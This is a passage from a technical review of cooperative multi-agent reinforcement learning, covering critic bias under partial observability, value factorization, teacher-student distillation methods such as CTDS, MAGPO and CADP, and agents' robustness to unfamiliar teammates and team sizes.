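Move Box is an exception, where bias may have helped by pushing the agents out of a poor solution that unbiased updates had led them into. In Recycling, each agent observes only its own battery level and has to infer its partner's from past observations. The state critic received both battery levels but did not help the agents cooperate. Lyu and colleagues recommend the history-state critic as the default for an unfamiliar task.

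The StarCraft result matters most for the wider debate because researchers have used these maps so heavily to compare methods. Each StarCraft agent observes every unit within a certain range without error, and units farther away rarely affect what it should do next, so its current observation is nearly enough to act on. Because history adds little, all the histories that lead to a state have about the same value, and averaging over them loses almost nothing. The state is also compact, while the histories contain a lot of redundant information that a critic has to learn to ignore.

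In other tasks, agents observe less, but memory still doesn't help them. In Meeting-in-a-Grid, two agents try to meet without being able to observe each other, but they can do well by always going to the same square and waiting there. According to Lyu and colleagues, MADDPG's critic was not biased in its original test tasks because the agents could observe almost everything.

More recent work suggests the problem with benchmarks goes further. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Ellis and colleagues that policies that ignore all observations and depend only on the time step can solve many of the original StarCraft maps. Ellis and colleagues responded with SMACv2, which randomizes starting positions and unit types. The 2025 paper reports that agents in other environments can also learn to ignore their observations, but that the same methods produce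 policies that use them when the task requires it.

*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) proposes a test for tasks with two conditions. Agents with memory must do significantly better than agents without it under matched training, and the trained agents' actions must depend on their histories. A task that fails this test reveals little about state-critic bias, so good results with a state critic on that task are weak evidence that one would work for agents such as search robots, which must remember where they have already looked.

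### When extra information helps a critic

The theorems above assume exact critics, so they leave out the main reason for using the state: it might speed up learning. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) analysed this for a single agent in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*. In an asymmetric actor-critic method, the critic receives more information than the actor.

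Their argument starts from the fact that real agents keep only a limited memory of their history, such as the last few observations. Different histories can then leave the same memory, which is called aliasing. Suppose an agent in the tiger game remembers only its latest clue, "left". Given this memory alone, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85. Given the full history, it is 0.97 if the earlier clue was also "left" and 0.5 if it was "right". A critic that receives only the agent's memory cannot distinguish the two cases.

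Lambrechts and colleagues derived upper limits on the error of each critic after a given amount of training:

$$\text{memory only: } \varepsilon_{\text{learn}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}} + \varepsilon_{\text{alias}}, \qquad \text{memory and state: } \varepsilon_{\text{learn}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}}.$$

The first term shrinks as training continues, the second comes from the limits of the critic's model, and the third arises because the critic trains on different situations from those it uses to estimate later rewards. The aliasing term grows with the gap between the probabilities given the full history and those given only the memory. More training does not remove it, but giving the critic the state does. This also removes a similar term from the bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best one.

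Giving the critic the hidden state may also increase one part of the error. The algorithm has to turn the critic's estimates into a change in the policy, and estimates that vary with the hidden state are harder to match with a policy that cannot observe it. The analysis covers one agent and linear models, and it compares upper bounds on the error rather than actual errors, so it gives a reason to expect faster learning but does not guarantee it. It does not conflict with the results of Lyu and colleagues, because the critic it analyzes receives the agent's memory together with the state.

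The critic may not need the whole state either. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, proved that a single agent's critic can receive any signal $i$ that depends on the state, along with the agent's history, without biasing the gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i \mid h}\big[\,Q(h, i, a)\,\big] = Q(h, a).$$

Ebi and colleagues tested this on 12 memory and navigation tasks with 20 runs each. A critic with a well-chosen partial signal did better than the full-state critics on tasks such as Car-Flag and Memory-Four-Rooms. It did slightly worse than a history-state critic on Heaven-Hell, and a critic with no extra information did best on Repeat First. For six tasks they report only their best-performing signal, which favours their method somewhat.

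They also built an artificial task in which the state has five features and the reward depends almost entirely on the fourth and fifth. The agent observes the first two. The score below is the total reward during training, averaged over ten runs.

| What the critic receives besides the history | Score (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 106 |
| Features 1, 2 and 3 | 108 |
| Features 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 123 |
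| All five features | 119 |

Scores varied by about 16,000 to 18,000 between runs, so the difference between the last two rows could be chance. The results still support the conclusion that the relevance of the signals matters more than their number. Ebi and colleagues propose two statistical tests for choosing signals, one of which works before training, on data from an agent that acts at random.

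The result probably extends to teams, because its proof relies on the same kind of averaging as the proof for history-state critics in teams. If it does, it would weaken the complaint that a central learner needs global information. For example, a warehouse critic could receive the robots' histories and the positions of blocked aisles instead of the full state.

### Value-based methods

In QMIX and its relatives, the state enters only through the mixing network. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the original theory behind these methods uses histories, whereas the implementations use the state. This mismatch could have caused serious errors, since the best joint action in a known state may be a bad choice for agents that don't know the state. In the tiger game, that action is always to open the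 safe door immediately, but the agents don't know which door is safe.

Marchesini and colleagues proved that QMIX avoids this problem because its monotonicity condition holds in every state. The state can change how much each agent's value counts, but not which action the agent ranks first. They proved the same for QPLEX, a more flexible successor. VDN does not use the state. Their argument does not cover weighted QMIX, a variant that gives more importance to good joint actions, and the only existing proof for that variant assumes that agents observe the full state.

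They also found that a mixing network given constant or random numbers instead of the state could perform as well or better. The state may therefore contribute less to these methods than researchers usually assume.

Bhati, Kadkol and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Asymmetric DQN*, use the state more directly and drop the mixing network. Their method, Dec-ADQN, trains a central evaluator $U(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})$ on the joint history, the state and the joint action. Each agent then trains its own value function $Q_i$ towards the same target as the evaluator:

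$$y = r + \gamma\, U(\mathbf{h}', s', \mathbf{a}'),$$

where $\mathbf{a}'$ contains the action that each agent's own value function currently ranks highest. The next actions come from the agents' separate policies, so the evaluator does not assume that they know the state. With exact training, each agent's function becomes the average of the central values over everything the agent cannot observe:

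$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\,\big].$$

Bhati and colleagues proved that if agents update one at a time and every step is exact, the method ends at a set of policies that no single agent can improve by changing alone, but that set may not be the best one. In the Climb Game, suppose both agents start with C, for a reward of 5. Agent 2 switches to B, which raises the reward to 6, and then agent 1 switches to B, which raises it to 7. Neither can now gain by changing alone, so the agents never reach the reward of 11 for choosing A together.

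In experiments with five runs per method, Dec-ADQN matched or outperformed VDN, QMIX, QPLEX and independent learners on all five kitchens of OvercookedV2, a version of the cooking game in which agents see only a small area around them. Its advantage was clearest where agents had to hand each other ingredients or share a narrow path. It was competitive on most SMAX maps.

It did worse than the factorization methods on the two SMAX maps modelled on SMACv2, where starting positions and unit types are random. Bhati and colleagues suggest that each agent has to average over many more possible situations there, which weakens the learning signal. Reducing the randomness improved the results, although it might have helped the other methods too. An unbiased method can still perform poorly when much is hidden from the agents.

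### Which methods are exposed

The bias arises when a critic receives the state instead of the agents' histories and the algorithm uses that critic to estimate later rewards. Centralized training does not require this, and methods differ in whether they do it.

| Method | What the central part receives | Exposed to state-critic bias? |
|---|---|---|
| VDN | The agents' individual values | No |
| QMIX, QPLEX | Individual values and the state | No, by the proof of Marchesini and colleagues |
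| Weighted QMIX | Individual values and the state | Unknown when agents do not observe the full state |
| COMA | The state and all actions in its best-known form | Yes, if agents need memory; a version with histories is not |
| MADDPG | All current observations, sometimes the state, and all actions | Yes, if agents need memory; hardly in its original test tasks |
| MAPPO | Depends on the implementation | Only if the critic lacks the histories |
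| IPPO | No global state | No |
| Dec-ADQN | Joint history, state and all actions | No, but the learning signal can be weak |

Lyu and colleagues describe MAPPO's critic as taking both the history and the state, which is the safe combination, but MAPPO users do not always include both. In the reward-design study that trained agents on SMAX, for example, the critic received the global state and the remaining time without the history. Agents in SMAX probably see enough that this matters little, but with the same critic inputs, a team of search robots could learn not to search.

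## Teachers that see what the agents will not see

In teacher-student training, a central teacher uses the whole team's information to choose actions, and the agents learn to copy the teacher from their own observations. A policy with full information is much easier to learn, and according to *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024), copying one also avoids the difficult exploration that partial observation otherwise requires. But the train-test mismatch is more direct than with a centralized critic, because the teacher's actions may depend on information that the agents never receive during execution.

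### The imitation gap

Suppose agent 2 can send a load to the left dock, send it to the right dock, or leave it in storage. One dock is correct, chosen at random with equal chances. The teacher is told which one during training, but agent 2 cannot observe it. The correct dock earns the team 1, the wrong one earns −1, and storage always earns 0.4.

The teacher always picks the correct dock and earns 1. Agent 2 observes the same thing in both cases, so by copying the teacher it learns to pick each dock half the time, which earns 0 on average. Without the signal, the best policy is to leave the load in storage, which earns 0.4, but the teacher never does that.

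Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the imitation gap. They proved that perfect copying produces the average of the teacher's policy over all the situations $s$ that look the same to the student:

$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s) \mid o\,\big].$$

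In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and only the teacher knows which end. If each end is ten steps away and the agent can see one square ahead, the teacher needs 10 steps, and an agent that picks a side and turns back if necessary needs 19 on average. An agent trained to copy the teacher steps left or right at random until it sees an end, which takes 81 steps on average, and it needs an average of 91 steps in total to reach the goal.

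The gap disappears if the teacher's action depends only on what the student can observe. *RAIL* (2026) gives this as a sufficient condition and reports that when the condition is not met, the resulting errors can lead the student into unfamiliar situations from which it does not recover.

Further reinforcement learning after copying a teacher often helps, but Weihs and colleagues describe a game in which copying first makes learning harder. One door gives a reward of 1 but needs a code. Of three other doors, one gives 2 and the others give −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The student learns to open one of these three at random, for an average reward of −0.67. To improve, it must first unlearn this habit and then find the code by chance.

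Their remedy is to have the student copy the teacher only in situations where a second network can predict the teacher's action from the student's observations. In other situations, the student learns from the reward. In the dock game, the prediction would stay at fifty-fifty, so agent 2 would learn from the reward and could discover storage.

### Copying values instead of actions

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *CTDS*, short for centralized teacher with decentralized student, apply the idea to value factorization. Training works as follows.

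1. The teacher has one value network per agent and a mixing network, as in QMIX. Each value network receives the observations of the whole team, as though its agent had unlimited sight.
2. The teacher controls the agents in the simulator, with occasional random actions, and learns from the team reward.
3. At the same time, each agent's student network, which receives only that agent's observations, learns to predict the teacher's value for every action.
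4. After training, the developer discards the teacher, and each agent takes the action that its student network values most.

Zhao and colleagues proved that a student that copies the teacher's values learns their average over the hidden information. In the dock game, the teacher's values for left and right are 1 and −1 or the reverse, so both average 0, while storage keeps its value of 0.4. The student therefore chooses storage and avoids the error it would make by copying the teacher's actions.

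In longer tasks, such a teacher can cause a different problem. Suppose agent 2 can also wait, which lowers the return by 0.1 and reveals nothing, or check the schedule, which lowers it by 0.15 and reveals the correct dock. The teacher already has this information, so it values waiting at 0.9 and checking at 0.85. The student copies both values and waits, and since it has learned nothing, it waits again. The best policy is to check the schedule and then deliver the load, for a return of 0.85. The teacher's values are correct only if whoever acts next has the teacher's information. Dec-ADQN, from the last section, avoids this problem because its targets use the agents' own policies.

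Zhao and colleagues tested CTDS on five StarCraft maps with five runs each. The table gives average win rates in per cent after 2 million steps.

| Base method | Without a teacher | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 10.4 | 35.1 | 25.9 |
| QMIX | 25.4 | 59.6 | 42.1 |
| QPLEX | 21.8 | 48.7 | 39.0 |

The students kept between a half and two-thirds of the teacher's gain, but the share varied widely. With QMIX on the map 2c_vs_64zg, the student won 80.6 per cent of games and the teacher 82.5. On MMM2 the teacher won 80.6 per cent, but the student won only 28.1, not much more than the 20.6 of QMIX alone. The agents could see only two units away in these tests, which favours a method that adds information. On the one map where Zhao and colleagues varied the sight range, up to 8, the advantage over QMIX shrank as the agents saw further.

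### Joint choices that separate agents cannot copy

Copying a teacher can fail even when the agents see everything it sees. In the number game from earlier, three agents each pick a number and succeed if the total is 10. Li and colleagues consider a teacher that chooses for them in sequence. It picks 3 or 4 at random for the first agent, 3 for the second, and whichever number completes the sum for the third. The teacher always succeeds, but if the agents copy it separately, the first and third each pick 3 or 4 at random, and the group succeeds only half the time.

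*Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in agents that learn from recorded data. Its teachers generate joint actions from random noise, and ordinary training can make them blend two good joint actions into a bad one. For example, if two vehicles can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, averaging the two options would steer them into it. Lee and colleagues prevent this by assigning each region of the noise to a single pattern of team behaviour before they train the teacher.

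Even with a clean teacher, the problem in the number game remains, because agents that act independently cannot reproduce a correlated choice. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried giving all agents the same random signal while they act. In the number game, an even random number could mean that the first agent picks 3 and the third picks 4, and an odd number the reverse. The agents don't need to exchange observations for this, but it would not help in the dock game, because a random number contains no information about the correct dock.

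### Keeping the teacher close to the agents

The strongest available teachers are often methods designed for centralized execution. The Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2022, processes all the agents' observations together and then generates their actions one at a time, with each action depending on the earlier ones. Sable, a newer method, also chooses actions in sequence. Either can serve as a teacher for agents that will act alone.

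MAGPO, the method of Li and colleagues, uses such a policy as a "guider" and repeats four steps.

1. The guider controls the team and collects experience.
2. The guider improves its policy with reinforcement learning.
3. The agents' separate policies learn to match the guider.
4. The algorithm resets the guider to the agents' policies. This is always possible in principle, because a central policy can ignore its extra information.

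The second step raises the probability of better actions by a limited amount:

$$\hat{\mu}(\mathbf{a} \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s)\,\exp\big(\eta\, Q(s, \mathbf{a})\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the agents' current joint policy and $\eta$ is the step size.

In the dock game, suppose agent 2 starts with equal probabilities for its three options and $\eta$ is 1. If the correct dock is on the left, the guider moves to 59 per cent left, 8 per cent right and 33 per cent storage. If it is on the right, the left and right figures swap. Agent 2 needs one policy for both cases, and the matching rule penalizes actions to which the guider gives low probability. Storage is the only option that has at least moderate probability in both cases, so exact matching moves agent 2 to 43 per cent storage. After ten rounds it chooses storage 96 per cent of the time. This works because the guider restarts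 from agent 2's policy each round, which keeps some probability on storage. A teacher trained to the end on its own would have stopped choosing it.

Real networks cannot be reset so exactly, so the practical version keeps the guider within a range of the agents' policies instead:

$$\frac{1}{\delta} < \frac{\mu(a_i \mid s, \text{earlier actions})}{\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)} < \delta.$$

With $\delta = 1.5$, if an agent would choose an action 30 per cent of the time, the guider should choose it between 20 and 45 per cent. Outside that range, the algorithm stops rewarding the guider for moving further away and adds a penalty that pulls it back. The agents also learn somewhat from the reward directly.

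Li and colleagues proved that the agents' joint policy never gets worse from one round to the next, but the proof assumes that every agent observes the full state. It therefore applies to the number game but not to settings with hidden information.

### Results on 43 tasks

Li and colleagues tested MAGPO on 43 tasks in six environments, with ten runs of 20 million steps for each method and task. They compared it with MAPPO, HAPPO, a version of CTDS that copies the teacher's policy directly, and MAT and Sable under centralized execution. They report that MAGPO beat all the CTDE methods, including CTDS, on 32 tasks and every method on 20. At least five of the 32 are ties when scores are rounded to two decimal places. The clearest results were in the simulated robot warehouse, where MAGPO outscored every other CTDE method on all 15 tasks.

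| Task | MAGPO | Direct copy (CTDS) | MAPPO | HAPPO | MAT, centralized | Sable, centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game, 3 agents | 153 | 112 | 156 | 153 | 68 | 154 |
| Number game, 5 agents | 158 | 20 | 143 | 119 | 87 | 48 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots, smallest layout | 31.0 | 14.4 | 26.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 43.6 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots, large layout, hard version | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
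| SMAX, 10 units against 11 (win rate) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

This version of the number game is harder and has a maximum score of 200. The target changes at every step, and an opponent tries to guess the first agent's number from its past choices. The agents earn 2 points for a correct total if the opponent guesses wrong and 1 point if it guesses right, so fixed roles lower their score.

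With three agents, Sable scored 154 and its direct copy scored 112, a clear imitation gap. With five agents, the copy scored only 20, but Sable scored only 48, so a weak teacher explains part of the failure. MAPPO did about as well as MAGPO with three agents, so a team does not always need a teacher. On the smallest warehouse layout, Sable outperformed MAGPO, which suggests that some of the benefit of central control did not carry over to separate agents.

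The guider in these tests received the agents' combined observations but not the global state. Li and colleagues suggest adding the state but did not try it. The results therefore show that teachers can use what teammates observe, but give little evidence on whether they can use information that only a simulator has.

MAGPO also needs tuning. A small $\delta$ worked better in the five-agent number game, where the guider tends to find strategies that separate agents can't copy. A larger one worked better on a warehouse task where the guider was easier to copy. The better choice of guider also depends on the task. MAT beat Sable both on its own and as a guider on a large warehouse task with eight robots, but Sable was better in both roles on a navigation task with ten agents.

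Li and colleagues also tested the case of robots with limited computing power, though on only one SMAX task. They kept the guider and critics at full size and shrank only the networks that the agents would use after training. MAGPO beat direct copying at every size, and its lead grew as the networks got smaller. Both methods transferred more from the large networks than MAPPO did.

*ACPO* avoids the need for a joint teacher. It also treats the agents as choosing in order during training, but gives each agent the probabilities of its predecessors' actions rather than the actions themselves. Agents that share the same view of the state can calculate these probabilities without communicating, so they can still use what they learned once training ends. In one test, two agents earned 5, 10 or 20 for choosing the same option, depending on the option, and −20 for choosing different ones. Both started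 with a 60 per cent preference for the option worth 5. Updating them independently or one at a time left them on that option, but ACPO led them to the one worth 20. MAGPO might get stuck too, because Li and colleagues show that its updates are equivalent to updating agents one at a time. When agents see different things, however, ACPO has to estimate the probabilities.

### Removing the extra information gradually

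CADP, the method of Zhou and colleagues, has no separate student. The agents exchange advice, and then give it up, as follows.

1. From its own observation, each agent's network calculates a message and a set of weights that determine how much each agent's message counts. The weights add up to 1, and one of them is for the agent's own message.
2. The network combines the weighted messages with the agent's observation and memory to choose an action. The team trains with QMIX or another standard method.
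3. Late in training, after about three-quarters of the steps in StarCraft, the algorithm adds a pruning loss that pushes each agent's weight on its own message, $c_{i,i}$, towards 1.
4. After training, each agent uses only its own message.

The pruning loss is

$$L_{\text{prune}} = -\sum_i \log c_{i,i}.$$

With five agents and equal weights, each agent contributes 1.61 to this loss. When an agent's weight on its own message reaches 0.95, that agent contributes only 0.05. Meanwhile, the agents keep learning from the reward, so their policies can adapt as the advice disappears.

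In *CADP*, the 2025 conference version of the work, Zhou, Liu and colleagues added the method to four existing algorithms. The table gives win rates in per cent without and with CADP.

| Base method | 5m_vs_6m | corridor | 3s5z_vs_3s6z |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 54 → 66 | 65 → 72 | 25 → 85 |
| QMIX | 43 → 68 | 70 → 84 | 24 → 93 |
| QPLEX | 57 → 73 | 20 → 37 | 8 → 96 |
| MAPPO | 85 → 97 | 96 → 98 | 35 → 90 |

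Removing communication gradually seems to matter. Zhou and colleagues also trained four methods that learn to send fewer messages, and then they cut off all communication. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z these methods won between 0 and 32 per cent of games, compared with 24 per cent for plain QMIX. Without advice, CADP's agents won almost no games until pruning began, and then they nearly caught up with the version that had advice. This also held when the researchers reduced the agents' sight range from 9 to 5 and then to 0.

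Extra information cannot explain all of CADP's gains, though. In Google's football simulator, each player already observes as much as the global state contains. CTDS students therefore did about as well as their teachers, and neither clearly beat QMIX. CADP still beat QMIX. Zhou and colleagues credit the exchange of advice, but a richer network might also have helped.

Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that CADP's agents share only their current observations and that pruning makes the learning problem harder as it proceeds. Their teacher shares the agents' memories, and separate student networks learn to copy its best action. Two changes prepare the teacher for the loss of communication:

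- The students gradually take over the collection of experience. In the StarCraft tests, the teacher's share falls from 100 per cent to 1 per cent over about three-quarters of training.
- When the algorithm estimates later rewards, it assumes half the time that the student will choose the next action. This reduces the error in the waiting example, where the teacher expected its own information to be available later.

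With these changes, the agents solved almost all episodes of Hallway, where agents that cannot observe one another must reach a goal at the same moment. Wojtala and colleagues know of no earlier method that solved it without communication during execution. They also found that copying the teacher's best action worked visibly better than copying all its values, as CTDS does. In the dock game, copying the best action would work worse, because the best action is always one of the docks.

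*CtoD-MAT* (Takayama and Fujita, 2026) turns MAT itself into a set of separate policies. The first agent in MAT's sequence has no earlier actions to take into account, so its input resembles that of an agent acting alone, and the same network can handle both cases. At first, every agent acts in the central sequence. A schedule then shrinks this group until all agents act alone, while another network, the mediator, selects which agents stay in it.

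CtoD-MAT won 98 per cent of games on 6h_vs_8z, compared with 88 for MAPPO and 59 for HAPPO. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z it won 88 per cent, compared with 78 and 66. On the other two maps it was level with MAPPO or slightly ahead. Takayama and Fujita have not yet tested how much the schedule and the mediator each contribute, and they did not compare the method with CTDS, CADP or MAGPO. Win rates from different papers can't be used for that comparison, since MAPPO won 78 per cent on 3s5z_vs_3s6z here and 35 per cent in the CADP tests.

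### Training with information that agents will lose

In most of these tests, agents that had a teacher did better than others that act on the same observations. They should have done worse if Shaik and colleagues are right that agents should train under the conditions they will work in. Training under different conditions did harm mainly when a method copied a teacher without adjusting it, or cut off communication abruptly.

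These tests are inconclusive, because most of the competing methods also used global information, in a critic or a mixing network. The CADP experiments did include independent learners, which CADP beat by a wide margin on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. But all the teams were tested in the simulator they had trained in, so the results can't show whether policies that learned from a teacher work elsewhere.

Some evidence supports Shaik and colleagues. In a two-dimensional version of the corridor task, Weihs and colleagues found that students learned better policies from teachers whose view was closer to their own. CADP, CtoD-MAT and the tutoring method also finish training with agents that act mostly or entirely on their own observations. Their designers agree that a policy has to adapt to the conditions in which it will be used, but not that training has to begin under those conditions.

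A teacher is least useful when agents have to gather missing information. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that an expert with privileged information never demonstrates the exploration that an agent without it needs. A teacher may also fail to demonstrate hints between teammates. If agent 1 could see the correct dock, it might park on that side so that agent 2 could infer which dock to use. A teacher that chooses both agents' actions gains nothing from this hint unless its training accounts for what agent 2 will not see.

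If agent 2 can't get the information from its sensors, its teammates' behaviour or a message, no training scheme can achieve more than 0.4 in the dock game. Gaining the remaining 0.6 requires giving agent 2 a better sensor or letting it communicate while it works.

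## When teammates or surroundings change

Shaik and colleagues claim that CTDE methods can be brittle when a team's members or surroundings change after training, whereas agents that train and act on their neighbours' messages can adapt. The experiments with teachers did not test this claim, because none of them made such changes.

Suppose a warehouse trains ten robots and then buys an eleventh. The central critic may have no inputs for the new robot's data, and the ten existing policies may perform poorly on a busier floor. The missing inputs matter only if training resumes, because the developer discards the critic before deployment. Any failures after deployment therefore come from the policies.

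### Networks that no longer fit

A MAPPO critic that concatenates 50-number observations from ten agents has 500 inputs, so its first layer has no weights for an eleventh agent's observation. QMIX has a similar limit because its mixing network takes one value from each of the ten agents. VDN only adds the agents' values, so it can include an eleventh.

Actors can have the same problem, and then it does affect the robots at work. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, note that the size of an agent's observation in StarCraft depends on how many allies and enemies the map has. A network trained for five marines against six therefore cannot run on a map with eight against nine. Independent learners with the same observation format would have this problem too.

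The new robot also needs a policy. If the team shares one network, the robot can run a copy, but a network that identifies each agent by one of ten codes has no code for an eleventh. In MADDPG or DG-MAPPO, every agent has its own network, so the developer has to give the new robot a copy of another robot's trained network.

These problems have fairly simple solutions. In *PC3D*, Akman and Kucharski (2026) trained teams of varying size while keeping the actor's input at a constant length. In one of their tasks, each agent observes only itself and the three nearest landmarks and teammates. For the critic, a developer can pad the input, reserving empty slots for the largest team expected. With 15 slots, the warehouse critic would have 750 inputs, and a sixteenth robot would still not fit.

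A more flexible solution is attention. The critic first turns each robot's observation into a vector $e_j$ of length $d$, using the same small network for every robot. It then combines these vectors:

$$z = \sum_j \alpha_j e_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot e_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_k \exp(q \cdot e_k / \sqrt{d})}.$$

Here $q$ is a vector that training adjusts so that the robots most relevant to the team's value receive the most weight. The weights always add up to 1, and $z$ has the same length for any number of robots. Ten equally relevant robots each have a weight of 0.1, and if an equally relevant eleventh joins, each weight falls to 0.091. One drawback of averaging is that ten robots in identical situations give the same $z$ as five, so the critic has to infer the team's size from the observations.

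### Habits that suit particular partners

A policy can also fail even when it runs without any technical problem. In the earlier corridor example, robots that train together settle on one side and never collide. But if each team is equally likely to settle on either side, robots from two separately trained teams collide half the time when they meet.

Researchers measure this by comparing self-play with cross-play. Let $\pi$ and $\pi'$ be pairs of policies from two separate training runs, and let $J$ be the expected return:

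$$J_{\text{self}} = \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi_1, \pi_2)\big], \qquad J_{\text{cross}} = \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi_1, \pi'_2)\big].$$

If passing safely is worth 1 and a collision 0, self-play in the corridor scores 1 and cross-play 0.5. With $m$ equally good conventions, cross-play scores $1/m$. According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), agents may fail to cooperate even with partners trained by the same algorithm with a different random seed. The corridor example does not require a central critic, because two independent learners also have to settle on a side.

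Ad hoc teamwork is the study of agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) distinguishes it from ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, where all the agents can train together. Wang and colleagues extended the problem to teams where several learners join several strangers, such as robots from two manufacturers working in one warehouse.

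Their appendix includes a useful test of the brittleness claim. They trained teams with three centralized algorithms (VDN, QMIX and MAPPO) and two independent ones (IPPO and independent Q-learning, or IQL). Then they mixed agents from teams trained with different algorithms in every proportion, from one outside agent to all but one. The table gives average returns on two StarCraft maps, where the maximum is 20.

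| Algorithm | 8 against 9: own team | 8 against 9: mixed | Loss | 10 against 11: own team | 10 against 11: mixed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 18.9 | 14.6 | 22% | 18.9 | 17.1 | 9% |
| VDN | 19.8 | 16.5 | 17% | 19.9 | 18.1 | 9% |
| QMIX | 19.8 | 16.8 | 15% | 19.9 | 18.3 | 8% |
| IPPO | 19.1 | 16.0 | 16% | 19.0 | 17.6 | 7% |
| MAPPO | 19.8 | 14.7 | 26% | 19.9 | 17.1 | 14% |

Teams from both kinds of training did worse with strangers. MAPPO lost more than IPPO on four of the study's five tasks, which fits the claim of Shaik and colleagues, but it also started from a higher score on those four. VDN and QMIX lost no more than IQL on either of these maps. Losses were larger on the map with five marines against six: 38 per cent for IPPO and QMIX and 48 per cent for MAPPO. Having a central learner does not seem to determine how much a team loses.

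All five algorithms in the comparison used a single shared network, so IQL and IPPO were not fully independent. Wang and colleagues also chose tasks on which separately trained teams clashed. They left out several others, including three marines against three, because mixing teams did little harm there. The losses in the table are therefore larger than a developer should expect on an arbitrary task.

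In a small study, *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) found no drop in average score when they replaced one agent. They trained two drones that chase targets and two observers that spot targets for them, using IPPO with a separate network and reward for each agent. The agents averaged 125 with their training partners and 129 when a policy from another algorithm, DDQN, replaced a randomly chosen agent in each episode.

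LeRoy and Kolb suggest that independent learning discourages rigid habits, because each agent's partners keep changing as they learn. But partners also keep changing when agents learn with a central critic, which the study did not test. A variant with shared networks scored about zero even with its own partners, so its scores can't be used to judge brittleness. The scores also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 140 to 180.

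### Training with many partners

The obvious remedy is to vary the partners in training. LeRoy and Kolb also tried this, giving each agent three policies from different algorithms and drawing one at random for every episode. These agents scored 175 with the unfamiliar partner, compared with 129 for plain IPPO, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the method needed three times as many steps in total.

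Wang and colleagues went further with a method called POAM, which trains agents to recognize what kind of partners they have.

1. At the start of each episode, the algorithm assembles a team from learners and from agents that the researchers had trained earlier with the five algorithms above.
2. Each learner's encoder network turns its own history $h_i$ into a short vector $e_i$.
3. Two decoder networks try to reconstruct from $e_i$ what the teammates observe and do. Training reduces the error

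$$L = \big\| f_o(e_i) - o_{-i} \big\|^2 - \log p\big(a_{-i}; f_a(e_i)\big),$$

where $o_{-i}$ and $a_{-i}$ are the teammates' observations and actions, and $f_o$ and $f_a$ are the decoders.

4. The policy takes both the agent's observation and $e_i$, so it can act differently with different partners. In use, the agent needs only the encoder and the policy.

POAM builds on IPPO, but its decoders need every teammate's observations and actions during training, so it is CTDE by Amato's definition. Compared with the same training without the encoder, POAM ended with higher returns on three of the five tasks and about the same returns on the other two.

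Both versions did worse with partners from new training runs than with familiar ones. POAM kept a clear advantage on three tasks and a small one on the other two. Training with varied partners therefore helps but does not remove the loss. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also find that training with diverse partners often does not make agents reliable with new ones. Their method instead blocks off parts of the environment during training, which exposes agents to a wide range of partners that play imperfectly.

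The number of learners matters as well as the variety of partners. In a game from Wang and colleagues, three agents each pick 0 or 1, and they win if exactly one of them picks 1. Strangers pick 1 a third of the time. A single learner who picks 1 with probability $p$ wins with probability

$$\tfrac{4}{9}(1-p) + \tfrac{4}{9}\,p = \tfrac{4}{9},$$

so every policy is equally good and it has nothing to learn. If the developer then puts two copies of this policy in a team with one stranger, they win with probability $(1-p)(\tfrac{1}{3}+p)$, which is at most 4/9. Two learners that had trained together could agree that one always picks 0 and the other always picks 1. They would then win whenever the stranger picks 0, two times in three.

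In the experiment, POAM agents trained in varying numbers won about 65 per cent of rounds with one stranger, while copies of an agent trained alone among strangers won 30 per cent. A warehouse that trains one robot to work with another manufacturer's fleet and then installs five copies could have the same problem.

### Team sizes that agents have not trained with

Akman and Kucharski provide the closest comparison of central and local critics when the size of a team changes. They used three tasks:

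- Coverage: agents spread out over as many landmarks as there are agents, without colliding. They trained in teams of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8.
- Foraging: agents collect food that may take several of them to lift. They trained in teams of 2, 4 and 6.
- Warehouse: robots fetch shelves along narrow aisles. They trained in teams of 2, 4, 6 and 8.

The final test used larger teams than any in training, with nine or ten agents in the coverage and warehouse tasks and seven or eight in foraging. The agents could not communicate and had no further training. Every method used a shared actor with a memory, so the first three rows below differ mainly in their critics. Scores are averages over five runs, with foraging scores multiplied by 100, and higher is better.

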